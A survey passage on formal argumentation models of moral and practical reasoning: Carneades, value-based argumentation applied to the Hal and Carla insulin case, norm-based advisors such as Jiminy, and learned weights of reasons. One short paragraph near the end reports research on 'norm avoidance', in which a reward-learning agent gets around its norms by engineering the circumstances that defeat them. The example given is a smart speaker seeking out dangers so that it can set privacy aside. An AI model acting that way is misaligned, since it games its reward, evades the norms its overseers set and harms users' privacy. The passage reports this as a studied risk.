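Walton regarded an argumentation scheme as a device for dialogue, which obliges anyone who uses it to answer certain questions. Prakken treats the same scheme as a defeasible rule in a logic. The two views are compatible, because a critical question can both identify a possible counterargument and tell the speakers what to investigate. The scheme from expert opinion has three premises: that a person E has expertise in some domain D, that E asserts a statement P, and that P belongs to D. The conclusion is that P is presumably true. The scheme's six critical questions lead to all three kinds of attack:

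| Critical question | Attack that an unfavourable answer supports |
|---|---|
| Is E credible as an expert source? | Undercutting |
| Is E an expert in D? | Undermining the first premise |
| What did E assert that implies P? | Undermining the second premise |
| Is E personally reliable? | Undercutting, for instance because E is biased |
| Is P consistent with what other experts assert? | Rebutting, with another expert's opinion |
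| Is E's assertion based on evidence? | Undercutting |

In Prakken's worked example, an economist asserts that lower taxes raise productivity. Since productivity is good, the scheme from good consequences supports lowering taxes. A weaker argument opposes lowering them because that increases inequality. A critic then asks whether the economist is reliable, and argues that he has political ambitions and that such people are usually unreliable about taxes. This undercuts the step from the economist's assertion to its truth, so the argument for lower taxes fails and the weaker argument from inequality is now justified. A defender replies that the economist is never on television, and that people who are never on television usually have no political ambitions. If this reply is stronger than the claim about his ambitions, the argument for lower taxes is justified again. If neither is stronger,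 both conclusions about taxes are only defensible.

The example shows that a verdict about what to do can depend on a distant question of fact, and that a formal model can keep track of the connection, which people often lose in a long discussion. But the model did not identify television appearances as something worth asking about.

Critical questions also differ in whether the person asking must back them with evidence. On Walton's view, as Prakken reports it, a critic who questions a premise obliges the arguer to support it, but a critic who suggests an exception or a counterargument must offer evidence before the arguer has to respond. Without such a rule, a critic could stop any argument by listing things that might be wrong with it.

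### Proof before an audience

Walton and Gordon (2015), in *Formalizing Informal Logic*, make a similar reply with a working program, the Carneades Argumentation System. Informal logic is the study of everyday argument that developed out of criticisms such as Toulmin's. A Carneades argument graph has statement nodes and argument nodes. Each argument node links any number of premises to a single conclusion, and is either for (pro) or against (con) that conclusion.

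An audience consists of a set of assumptions, which must be consistent with one another, and an assignment of weights between 0 and 1 to arguments. From these the program computes whether each remaining statement is in, out or undecided. When arguments on both sides have acceptable premises, the result depends on a proof standard, an idea that Gordon, Prakken and Walton, in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, applied separately to each issue in a dispute. Walton and Gordon define four standards, counting only arguments that are in:

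- Dialectical validity requires at least one pro argument and no con argument.
- Preponderance of the evidence requires a pro argument that weighs more than every con argument. This is the default.
- Clear and convincing evidence also requires the strongest pro argument to exceed the strongest con argument by more than a set threshold.
- Beyond reasonable doubt requires all this and, in addition, that the weakest con argument weigh less than a second threshold. "Weakest" is probably a slip for "strongest", since otherwise adding a trivial objection could help a claim to meet the standard.

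Walton and Gordon apply the system to an example from *Challenge and Response* (1971), Carl Wellman's book on justification in ethics. In the example, you should take your son to the cinema even though your lawn needs cutting, because the film is ideal for children and will be gone by tomorrow. The graph has two pro arguments and one con argument. They give no numbers, so suppose that the audience accepts all three premises and gives a weight of 0.6 to the film's being ideal for children, 0.5 to its leaving tomorrow and 0.4 to the state of the lawn. Under preponderance of the evidence you should go, since 0.6 is more than 0.4. Under clear and convincing evidence with a threshold of 0.3, the margin of 0.2 is too small, so the conclusion is not acceptable. The conclusion that you should stay at home is not acceptable either, because its only argument is the weaker one, yet the parent, like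 Hal, has to do one or the other.

Suppose a keener gardener gives 0.4 to each argument for the film and 0.5 to the lawn. The film loses even under preponderance of the evidence, and it would still lose with ten arguments of weight 0.4 in its favour. Walton and Gordon write that the two pro arguments, "taken together", should prevail if family values outweigh home care, but their proof standards compare only individual arguments. They deliberately left out addition because adding weights counts the same consideration twice unless the arguments are independent. Members of an audience can combine arguments themselves if they take responsibility for avoiding double counting.

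The caution is reasonable, because even Wellman's two reasons for going to the film depend on each other. The fact that it is the last showing is hardly a reason to go if the film is dull, and a delightful film can wait until the lawn is done if it runs for another month.

A later version of Carneades can represent this. Gordon and Walton (2016), in *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, give each scheme a function that computes an argument's weight, based partly on which of its premises hold. A designer could write a function that gives the case for the film a weight of 0.8 if it is both suitable and about to close, and 0.2 if only one of these is true. A failed premise then weakens the argument without removing it. An issue can also have more than two options, as when someone chooses between several cars.

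Gordon and Walton also concede that balancing pros and cons is arguably more typical of human argument than the exchange of attacks that Dung set out to model. Such balancing is also hard to fit into the usual procedure, in which a program first generates a graph of attacks and then evaluates it, because the weight of one argument may depend on whether its premises are acceptable, which may depend in turn on the weights of other arguments. Kock could agree with all of this, but Gordon and Walton respond by building another formal model, in which someone still has to write the function that produces the weights.

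### Ten features of informal logic

Walton and Gordon collected ten features that writers on informal logic treat as characteristic of it, to test whether it can be formalised. Three concern the structure of arguments: whether premises support a conclusion jointly or separately, whether arguments form chains, and whether one premise supports several conclusions. Three more are standards for a good argument, that its premises be relevant, acceptable and sufficient. The other four are the weighing of pros and cons, the analysis of real arguments, the construction of new ones and the role of the audience. Walton and Gordon claim that Carneades can model almost all ten.

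The claim is most convincing for the shape of arguments, which a graph displays directly. Carneades also helps to construct arguments by searching for a path from what the audience accepts to the conclusion the speaker wants. The claim is less convincing for the acceptability of premises. In Carneades, a premise is acceptable if the audience accepts it or if other arguments prove it to the required standard, so the prejudices of a bigoted audience qualify. This may be adequate for describing persuasion, but it does not establish which premises deserve acceptance.

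Walton and Gordon call relevance the weakest link in their case, and they had not yet modelled it. They suggest that an argument is relevant to a claim if a path in the graph leads from one to the other. On this test, an argument becomes relevant as soon as someone draws the connecting arrow. In Govier's seal hunt example, anyone who enters the slaughter of pigs as a reason has already assumed that it is relevant, which is what the critics dispute.

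Prakken's course text describes a different notion of relevance, which applies to moves in a dialogue. An attacking move is relevant if it changes whether the opening claim currently stands. A protocol that requires relevance keeps speakers to the point, but they can still avoid defeat by asking "why?" about one premise after another. One remedy is a third party who can order the challenger to argue for the opposite. The protocol is also too rigid for some good questioning. Prakken imagines a witness who testifies that the suspect was at home with him. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether it was the summer holiday, and finally whether all students are away in the summer. The first two questions do not openly challenge anything the witness has said, and their purpose becomes clear only with the third.

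Walton and Gordon also admit that nobody can apply Carneades mechanically to real arguments "without relying on the intuitions of a human user", because finding an argument in ordinary prose often requires a grasp of implicit premises and nuances. The program can help the user match a text to a scheme, look for missing premises and ask the right critical questions. This answers Govier only in part, since the user must still supply the judgement that she thought no set of rules could capture.

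### Who supplies the settings

Together, the two systems show that a formal model can represent context, procedure and audience as settings, and that we can then see exactly how the verdict changes when a setting does. Somebody must still choose the settings, and in a moral dispute that choice may be as contentious as the original question.

Selinger and Koszowy (2016) make this point about proof standards in *Considering Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*. They think Carneades is too liberal in letting users change the standard by clicking on a menu, and they doubt that standards from Anglo-American courts suit French people arguing about their cuisine. They propose that the description of an audience include a rule assigning a standard to each type of dialogue. This would record the choice of standard, but people could still argue about it, and Selinger and Koszowy ask which proof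 standard should apply to that argument.

They also object that Carneades handles doubt crudely, because an audience can only accept a premise, reject it or leave it undecided. If Hal thinks that Carla probably has money, accepting the premise ignores his doubt, while leaving it undecided may block his argument. Doubts can also accumulate. If an argument needs two independent premises, each with a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true is 0.49, yet an audience that accepts each premise will treat the argument as fully supported.

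Selinger and Koszowy's most far-reaching objection is that audience weights make the strength of an inference relative to a social group. They would let audiences differ only in their assumptions. That suits disagreements about facts, such as whether Carla has money. But the opposing sides in Kock's taxation example may agree on every fact and still give the same reasons different weights. A model without audience weights could represent their dispute only by turning the weights into statements that each side accepts or rejects, such as "equality matters more than productivity".

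Some settings, such as who must prove what, are less visible than a weight or a proof standard. The Carneades scheme for practical reasoning treats the legitimacy of the value at stake as an assumption, which the arguer must defend if anyone questions it. It treats harmful side effects as an exception, which the critic must prove. In Walton and Gordon's example, Bob wants to take a medicine for indigestion, and Alice objects that it may cause internal bleeding, which she can prove from the warning on the bottle.

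If Hal reasons with the same scheme, the danger to Carla is an exception too. Someone must prove that she cannot replace the insulin, and the only person who could is absent, so his argument succeeds. If the designer had made her safety an ordinary premise, Hal would have had to prove that she had the money to replace the insulin. He does not know whether she does, so his argument would fail and he would die.

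## Choosing between actions by argument about values

Of the settings that a designer has to supply, the ranking of values has received the most formal work. Bench-Capon and Atkinson have built the most developed formal account of practical moral argument around it. They draw on Perelman and on the contrast behind the two deadlocks over taxation, which the philosopher John Searle explained as a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, but in deciding what to do people try to make the world fit their wishes, so they may reasonably disagree even when they agree on all the facts. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* therefore lets an audience's values determine which objections to a proposal succeed, but never what the facts are.

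### A scheme for proposing an action

One of Walton's schemes for practical reasoning has two premises: an agent has a goal, and a certain action is enough to achieve it. A critic may ask whether some other action would achieve the goal too. If one would, nothing in the scheme gives the agent a reason to prefer either. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore split the goal into the situation that the action produces, the features of it that the agent wants, and the value that makes them worth wanting:

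- in circumstances R
- do action A
- to reach new circumstances S
- which realise goal G
- and promote value V.

In Hal's case, R is that he has no insulin and Carla has some, A is taking hers, S is that he has insulin and she has none, G is that he stays alive, and V is life. Carla's objection is based on her being left without insulin, a part of S that Hal does not seek and would rather ignore.

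The list of critical questions has grown from sixteen to seventeen. They fall into four groups according to what they challenge:

| Challenge | What the critic may ask | In Hal's case |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances as described? Are they possible at all? Are the action, its consequences and the goal possible? | Is there any insulin in Carla's house? |
| Effects | Will the action have these consequences, and will they realise the goal? Does it have a side effect that demotes this value or another one? Does it promote some other value? Could other people act so that things turn out differently? | Will Carla die? Will she buy more insulin? |
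| Values | Does the goal promote the value? Is the value legitimate? | Does it serve life to save one person by endangering another? |
| Alternatives | Is there another way to reach the same consequences, goal or value? Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value? | Could Hal pay for what he takes? |

A critic can challenge a motive by asking whether the action promotes some other value. If a government proposes speed cameras to save lives, a critic may reply that it really wants to save money. The critic is then disputing the government's justification, not the use of cameras.

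### Attacks that succeed for some audiences

Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework extends Dung's pair of arguments and attacks with a set of values, a function *val* that assigns to each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, each of which is an ordering of the values. An argument X defeats an argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank *val*(Y) above *val*(X). An attack therefore also succeeds when both arguments promote the same value, or when the audience has no preference between their values. As in ASPIC+, the defeats then form an ordinary Dung graph.

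Ranking values can break the deadlock between lowering taxes for productivity and raising them for equality. An audience that ranks equality first disregards the attack from the productivity argument, so only the argument for higher taxes survives. In larger graphs, any cycle of attacks that involves at least two values breaks where an argument for a lower-ranked value attacks one for a higher-ranked value. If every cycle involves at least two values, each audience with a complete ranking gets exactly one preferred extension, which a program can find quickly.

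An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if at least one does, and indefensible if none does. "Objectively" here means only that the argument is accepted however people rank the listed values, provided they already agree on what the arguments are and which attacks which. Even this can take a lot of computation to check. Ten values have more than three million strict orderings, and deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete while deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete, so both problems are computationally hard. An agent that knows its own ranking can quickly decide whether to accept an argument, but it may take far longer to determine whether every other ranking would lead to the same decision.

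### Hal and Carla before two audiences

Bench-Capon models the dispute between Coleman and Christie with four arguments, each of which attacks the one before it:

- *Necessity* promotes life. Hal may take the insulin, because people may use another's property to save their own lives.
- *Property* promotes property. It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- *Compensation* also promotes property. If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
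- *Poverty* promotes life. Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he were unable to pay, and he has no obligation to pay if he is able.

Coleman needs only the first three. Nothing then attacks Compensation, which defeats Property for every audience, so everyone should accept that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it. Christie adds Poverty, and the audiences divide:

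| | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty against Compensation | Succeeds | Fails |
| Compensation against Property | Has no effect, since Compensation has fallen | Succeeds |
| Property against Necessity | Fails | Has no effect, since Property has fallen |
| Arguments accepted | Necessity, Property, Poverty | Necessity, Compensation, Poverty |
| Verdict | Hal may take the insulin and need not pay | Hal may take the insulin and must pay |

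Necessity and Poverty are objectively acceptable, while Property and Compensation each depend on the audience. In a plain Dung graph, Poverty, which Christie offered in Hal's defence, would lead to a verdict against him, because it would defeat Compensation, so Property would be accepted and Necessity rejected.

The life-first column also partly accommodates Kock's point that the reasons on the losing side remain good. This audience accepts Property but does not act on it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call such an argument ineffective, to distinguish it from one that another argument has defeated. The distinction is useful, but its consequence here is awkward, because the audience that still recognises a wrong to Carla is the one that excuses Hal from paying.

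A larger version of the graph has a more serious fault: it permits Hal to save his life only if the audience ranks property above life. This version adds the argument that Hal is endangering Carla's life. The new argument, *Danger*, promotes life and attacks Necessity. Compensation attacks Danger, because Carla can replace the insulin if Hal pays her. For the life-first audience, Poverty still defeats Compensation, so Danger stands and defeats Necessity, and Hal may not take the insulin. For the property-first audience, Compensation survives and defeats Danger, so he may take it.

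Bench-Capon calls this result interesting, but it seems to be an artefact of how the graph assigns values. The reply that Carla can replace her insulin is a claim about what would happen, and the graph assigns it the value of property only because it is part of the same argument as the claim about her rights. An audience that ranks life first can therefore disregard the reply, even though it concerns whether Carla will live. The graph also uses a single value for both lives, so it cannot distinguish an audience that favours Hal from one that favours Carla.

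Bench-Capon addresses the first problem by treating fact as a special value that every audience must rank highest. If it is a fact that Carla has plenty of insulin, Danger is defeated and both audiences accept Necessity. If the fact is in dispute, each ordering of values can have two preferred extensions, one for each version of the facts. Someone who wants to persuade a determined opponent must then win under both versions, because the opponent may believe whichever one is more convenient.

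### Generating the arguments from a model of the situation

So far a person has written the arguments by hand. In their later treatment of the case, Atkinson and Bench-Capon derive them from a transition system, a diagram of possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. Three yes-or-no facts describe each person: whether they have insulin, whether they have money and whether they are alive. Since anyone with insulin is alive, each person can be in one of six states, and the pair can be in one of 36. Hal starts without insulin and both start alive, so there are four possible starting points, depending on who has money.

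Each arrow in the diagram represents a joint action, which is what Hal and Carla both do at that step. Joint actions matter because one person seldom controls the outcome. When Hal takes the insulin and Carla has money, she lives if she buys more and dies if she does nothing. The modeller labels each arrow with the values it promotes or demotes for each person. A death demotes life, and running out of money demotes freedom, understood as the ability to act.

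Applying the scheme then means searching the diagram. From all four starting points, Hal dies if both do nothing, which yields the argument that he should take the insulin. If neither has money and Hal takes it, Carla dies, which yields an argument against taking it. The critical questions supply the attacks. For example, questioning whether the circumstances are as described means questioning whether the agent has the right starting point, which produces the argument that Carla does have money. Together, the scheme and the questions produce thirteen arguments. A person still decides which facts to record and how to label the arrows, but after that Hal cannot overlook an objection just because it is inconvenient.

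Because the values now belong to particular people, an ordering can express how much Hal cares about Carla. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that everybody ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom, and consider five orderings. Working through their conditions gives these verdicts:

| Hal's ordering, highest first | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
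|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial: both lives equally, then both freedoms equally | Leave it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it; paying is optional |
| Self-interested: his life, her life, his freedom, her freedom | Take it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it without paying |
| Selfish: his life, his freedom, her life, her freedom | Take it | Take it | Take it without paying | Take it without paying |
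| Noble: her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom | Leave it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it and pay |
| Sacrificial: her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom | Leave it | Leave it | Take it only if he pays | Take it only if he pays |

They identify the impartial ordering with morality, arguing that people who did not know whether they would be Hal or Carla would have no reason to favour either. The selfish ordering gives what is merely prudent for Hal.

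Hal knows only his own finances, however, so he needs an action he can defend whether or not Carla has money. If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay. Paying is required if Carla has no money and acceptable if she has some, whereas to defend not paying he might have to claim that his freedom matters more than her life. This is close to Coleman's verdict, but it rests on Hal's ignorance of Carla's finances, whereas Coleman appealed to her property rights. It also counts against Christie's view that what Hal may do when he has no money determines what he owes when he has some.

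If Hal has no money, whether he should take the insulin under the impartial ordering depends on the column, so he cannot be sure of acting correctly. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it excusable, because insisting that he leave it would require him to die even though Carla might only have lost some money. They grade conduct by the ordering needed to justify it. Self-interested acts are excusable, noble acts are praiseworthy, and sacrificial acts go beyond what morality requires. A label of *in* or *out* cannot express these distinctions.

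The result in the top left cell of the table is less convincing. If neither has money, one person will die whatever Hal does, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that an impartial legislator would be indifferent between the two outcomes. Yet under the impartial ordering, Hal should leave the insulin, because Carla's argument attacks his but not the reverse. With the two lives ranked equally, her attack succeeds and no argument counters it. Many people would defend this verdict by distinguishing between killing and letting die, but the model contains no such distinction.

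### Where the ordering comes from

The most obvious objection to the approach is that its conclusions depend mostly on an ordering of values that comes from outside the model. Atkinson and Bench-Capon justify ranking life above freedom on the grounds that only the living can exercise freedom. This argument is contestable, since one thing can be necessary for another without mattering more. But because it appears in their prose and not in the graph, Hal can't examine it and Carla can't attack it.

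The main reply uses Modgil's extended frameworks, in which an argument can attack an arrow, meaning an attack by one argument on another. The statement that life matters more than property becomes an argument that attacks the arrow from Property to Necessity. The opposite statement attacks arrows in the other direction, and the two statements attack each other. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon show how to rewrite such a framework as an ordinary Dung graph, whose nodes include claims such as "Property defeats Necessity", and describe how an ordering of values can emerge from the argumentation itself.

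This meets the objection that nobody can argue about the ordering, but it doesn't guarantee that the argument will settle anything. Two opposed preferences that attack each other are deadlocked just as the original arguments were. In the version that Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe in their survey, a further node representing the audience breaks the deadlock. If nobody has a winning reason for ranking life first, the modeller has again supplied the answer by choosing the audience. Human beings are not obviously better off, since their reasons run out somewhere too, but a machine's designer fixes the stopping point in advance for every case the machine will meet.

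In law, the ordering of values can also come from past decisions. In *Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. One argument was that mere pursuit gives no right to an animal, a rule that keeps the law clear. Another was that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, a rule that protects the useful activity of hunting vermin. The court found for Pierson, in effect ranking clarity above useful activity. Researchers in AI and law have built systems that infer such rankings from precedents and apply them to new cases. The method works because courts have the authority to settle a ranking, at least until a later court changes it. No court has that authority over morality, so a machine that inferred its ranking from people's past choices would still need a reason to think that they had chosen well.

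A third source of value orderings is conversation. In a persuasion dialogue, the listener's ordering is the one that matters, so a speaker may have to find out what the listener cares about and drop the argument that convinced the speaker. In deliberation, nobody's ordering has priority, and part of the purpose is to find one that all can accept. Combining the orderings of several parties is a separate problem with its own methods.

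### Several values, in different amounts

The original framework gives each argument exactly one value, fixed in advance. *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) uses the Dutch debate about tax relief on mortgage interest to show what this leaves out. A strict economic liberal could object that the relief distorts the housing market, yet the country's main liberal party long defended it. Verheij suggests that a key reason was that it softened high tax rates for high earners. The policy thus demotes one liberal value and promotes another, and people may dispute whether it does either. Verheij translates value-based frameworks into a logic called DefLog, in which one can argue about whether a policy promotes a value as well as about the policy itself.

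*Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2007) also generalises the framework so that an argument can promote several values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon had already done this informally in the insulin case, where the argument for compensation promotes both Carla's life and her freedom. The restriction to one value is therefore a weakness only of the first version. Without it, whoever supplies the ordering must also say whether one important value outweighs two lesser ones.

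Amounts are harder to handle. In the standard transition system, an action promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it alone, so saving one life counts the same as saving a thousand. Since the ordering of values is strict, the smallest gain in a higher value also outweighs any loss in a lower one. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's road safety example, speed cameras save lives but intrude on privacy, while educating motorists saves lives but costs money. If the audience ranks budget first, then life, then freedom, the government should install cameras. If life and freedom swap places, it should do nothing. Neither verdict depends on how many people would otherwise die or how intrusive the cameras are, although most voters would want to know both.

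One response is to divide amounts into bands. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do this for the Ultimatum Game, an economic experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The average offer across 75 sets of results was about 40 per cent, and responders often reject low offers. If players cared only about money, proposers would offer almost nothing and responders would accept it. The model sorts offers into those above half, exactly half, below half but acceptable to the responder, and insulting. A responder who ranks contentment above money rejects an insulting offer, while one with the opposite ranking accepts it.

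Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that value profiles for cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life predicted offers and rejections very close to those found in fifteen small societies. This is encouraging evidence that value orderings can describe how people choose. It is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about new cases, because the experimenters had already proposed cooperation and trade to explain their results.

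The other response is to measure values. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) treat compliance with a norm as yes-or-no and the promotion of a value as a matter of degree. In the simplest version of their sketch, a function scores each action in each state by how much it promotes a given value, and the agent picks the highest-scoring action that the norms allow. If the designer combines several values by weighting them, a ruinous loss of property can outweigh a tiny risk to life, which is impossible under a strict ordering that ranks life above property. Weighting also assumes that values share a common unit, which Kock denied. Sileno and Zurek note that the assessments need not be numerical and may leave some options unranked, but an agent that has to act then needs another way to choose among those options.

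### Virtues as orderings of values

Bench-Capon (2020), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, compares three ways to build a machine that behaves ethically, based on rules, consequences and virtues. The machine only has to behave as an ethical person would, and the ethical theory is its designer's. The test case is based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each agent works or plays. Work produces enough food for the winter and a surplus. An agent that played has to ask a worker for food and dies if the worker refuses. The worker can give the surplus away or feast on it.

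A designer who relies on rules can delete the option of playing. Bench-Capon thinks this suits small, closed systems, but an agent designed this way cannot break a rule even when it should, as when a driver has to cross to the wrong side of the road to avoid a pedestrian. An agent that calculates consequences needs a function for scoring outcomes and a search procedure, much like a chess program. It does well as long as its model of the situation is complete, as it is in chess.

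The third design uses value-based argumentation and defines virtues and vices by how an agent orders needs. Bench-Capon borrows the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from food and safety through belonging and esteem to self-fulfilment. An agent is selfish if it puts its own higher need before another's more basic one, altruistic if it does the reverse, and sacrificial if it gives up a basic need of its own for another's higher one. The hierarchy gives another answer to where the ordering comes from, since people share these needs even when their tastes and ambitions differ. On this account the grasshopper should have worked, because playing all summer either risks its life or relies on the ant to give up a feast.

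The hierarchy does not settle what the ant should do in winter. Food is a more basic need than feasting in company, so refusing the grasshopper looks selfish. But Bench-Capon argues that the grasshopper brought this on itself, and that norms collapse if nobody punishes those who break them, as simulations have found. Refusal then counts as justice, and sharing as tolerance. Bench-Capon grants that death is a draconian penalty and sees room for forgiving a first offence, but leaves the choice between justice and limited tolerance to the society concerned. The designer, who supplies the virtues and their priority, therefore decides whether refusal counts as selfish or just.

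Bench-Capon's better argument for this design is that it lets an agent explain its actions. When something goes wrong, a rule-following agent can report only that it obeyed its rules, and a calculating agent only that it maximised its score. An agent that evaluates arguments has a record of which ones it accepted, which it rejected and the preferences that decided between them. People make and judge excuses in the same terms, so they can tell a mistake about the facts from a selfish ordering of values. This matters for practical adequacy because Hal has to answer to Carla afterwards.

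The design can also take in arguments from outside its own model. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun, which the designer never foresaw. The grasshopper can tell the ant that refusing means death, and the ant can add this argument to its graph and hand over the food. But the grasshopper could be bluffing, so the ant also has to judge whom to believe.

How much this helps depends on the kind of decision. Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues, in *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, argue that a single scheme for practical reasoning makes sense only in limited, well-defined domains. A doctor choosing a drug for a known condition has a few candidates and a short list of factors to weigh, such as efficacy, side effects and cost. For a student deciding what to do after leaving school, there is no known limit to what might be relevant, and the goals themselves may need scrutiny. They conclude that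 programs should support people's decisions rather than make them, and should show their reasoning so that users can question and alter it. Hal's case seems well defined only because the transition system records nothing except insulin, money and survival. An agent that relied on it would never consider asking a neighbour for insulin unless somebody suggested it.

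## Norms, weighted reasons and the claims of several parties

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's models, one agent chooses using one ordering of values. A machine in a home or hospital has to answer to several people, who may follow different norms or weigh the same fact differently. Four systems published between 2023 and 2026 use formal argument to reach a moral verdict in such cases. They differ mainly in what someone must supply beforehand.

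### A council of stakeholders

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, ask whose morality a machine should follow. They reject majority rule, and they also reject a fixed ranking in which, say, the law always comes before the user. Their advisor takes its name from the cricket who advises Pinocchio. It holds a separate set of norms for each stakeholder, which the stakeholders provide in advance. The norms are of three types:

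- A regulative norm attaches an obligation to a situation, such as "if the device collects data, protect the user's privacy".
- A permissive norm states an exception to an obligation.
- A constitutive norm says that one thing counts as another, for example that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The program chains norms into arguments in the style of ASPIC+ and treats every rule as defeasible. Permissive and constitutive norms take priority over obligations. All stakeholders share one list of which conclusions conflict. A moral dilemma exists when conflicting obligations appear in the extensions the program computes.

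In the main example, a smart speaker in Norway picks up signs of a grave danger to society. The law requires the manufacturer's devices to comply with the law, and requires anyone doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The user wants devices that collect data to protect privacy, but also wants devices that learn of a grave danger to report it. The manufacturer wants a device that detects such a danger to collect data without the user's permission, and accepts that its registration in Norway counts as doing business there. The program looks for agreement at four levels:

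| Level | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluates each party's arguments separately | The law: comply with the law. The user: protect privacy. The manufacturer: collect data without permission. |
| 2 | Puts all the arguments in one graph | Either collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Also builds arguments from the norms of different parties | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report; or collect data and report; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
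| 4 | Applies norms about which party takes priority | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

At Level 3, the manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about business together yield an argument for complying with the GDPR, which neither party could have built alone. This makes the device's choice harder, because it now has three options instead of two. In a variant of the example, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy. The combined argument then defeats both the user's argument for privacy and the manufacturer's argument for collecting data, and the only remaining option is to comply with the law and report the danger.

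In the main example, two priority norms settle the dilemma at level 4. The law outranks the manufacturer because the device collects data, and it outranks the user because there is a danger. Without the danger, a third norm would rank the user above the law. Liao and colleagues take these priorities as given. If the norm about danger instead ranked the user above the law, the argument for privacy would defeat the arguments for complying with the law and for reporting, and the device would not report.

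The program can explain its verdict by tracing the graph. It recommends reporting because the only argument against reporting, the one from privacy, loses to the argument for complying with the law. This explanation is odd because no legal norm in the example requires reporting, and the duty to report is the user's own norm. That duty prevails only because the shared list marks complying with the law as conflicting with protecting privacy, although it marks complying with the GDPR as compatible with protecting privacy. A user who read the explanation could find this entry and object to it, which is an advantage over an opaque system, but the program contains no argument to support the entry.

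Liao and colleagues prove that accepted facts and obligations are consistent, and illustrate the system with variants of the smart speaker, but they report no experiments. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) finds that the design often works poorly in large and uncertain environments, where the results of an action are unclear and there may be no way to avoid breaking a rule. Alcaraz therefore combines it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Advisors that use argumentation supervise the agent, and Alcaraz tests the combination in simulated taxi environments. Users often have to write the norms for such a system by hand, so Alcaraz also adds an algorithm that extracts arguments from data.

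Alcaraz also describes the risk of norm avoidance, in which a learning agent gets around its norms, for instance by bringing about the circumstances that defeat them. If the smart speaker learned by reward and received more of it when it could set privacy aside, it would have an incentive to find dangers.

### Weights learned from judged cases

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, start from the view, shared by many moral philosophers, that whether an act is required, permissible or forbidden depends on the balance of reasons for and against it. An outweighed reason keeps its force, as Kock insisted. The system takes as input a graph of the options, the facts that count for or against each, and the facts that change the weight of a reason. Facts of this last kind are amplifiers, which increase the weight, attenuators, which reduce it,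 and undercutters, which cancel it.

In their example, your mother gave you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is now sitting next to you, and you can either eat the cake or give it to her.

| Fact | Bearing | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | For eating it | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | For eating it | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | For giving it to her | 3 |
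| She would enjoy it | For giving it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy earlier today | Against giving it to her | 3 |
| She regrets the theft | Attenuates the reason from the theft | 2 |
| Your mother releases you from the promise | Undercuts the reason from the promise | 3 |

Under the simplest rule, a reason's final weight is its default weight plus the weights of any amplifiers, minus those of any attenuators. The result cannot fall below zero, and an undercutter sets it to zero. An option's score is the total weight of the reasons for it minus the total weight of the reasons against it. The options with the highest score are permissible, and if there is only one, it is required.

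In this case the promise's weight drops to 0 and the theft's to 1. Eating the cake then scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you would have to give it to your niece. Without the release and the regret, eating would have scored 4 and giving 2, so you would have had to eat it. With only the release or only the regret, the scores would have been equal and you could have done either. A modifier can weaken or cancel a reason for an act, but cannot turn it into a reason against it.

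Alcaraz and colleagues also define a rule that multiplies weights and two that mix addition with multiplication. Researchers call this type of rule a gradual semantics because it gives each argument a degree of strength instead of accepting or rejecting it.

The weights in the example are stipulated, but the system can learn weights from cases. Given the graph without its weights and a set of cases in which someone has judged which options were permissible, a genetic algorithm searches for weights that reproduce the judgements. It starts with ten lists of weights, every weight set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and scores each list by the number of cases it gets right. It tends to keep the better lists, replaces others by splicing pairs of lists together, changes some weights at random, and repeats this for 100 rounds.

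To test the algorithm, Alcaraz and colleagues generated random graphs with five options. From each they drew 500 cases and used hidden weights to compute the correct verdicts. They trained the algorithm on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300. With 50 facts in the graph, it was right in about 90 to 95 per cent of new cases, depending on the rule for combining weights. With 100 facts, it was right in more than 80 per cent. Accuracy stayed between 90 and 95 per cent when the researchers replaced the correct verdicts in up to 40 per cent of the training cases with random ones.

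Surprised by this resistance to error, Alcaraz and colleagues ran a further test in which they learned nothing from the cases and gave every fact a weight of 2.5. The verdicts were still right 62 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with at most about 20 per cent for picking one of five options at random. They attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of the accuracy to good weights, but by their own figures learning adds only 22 to 28 points. The rest comes from the graph, which records which facts matter and on which side. Setting every weight to 2.5 doesn't change the verdicts in the cake example either. You must still give the cake to your niece, and without the release and the regret you must still eat it.

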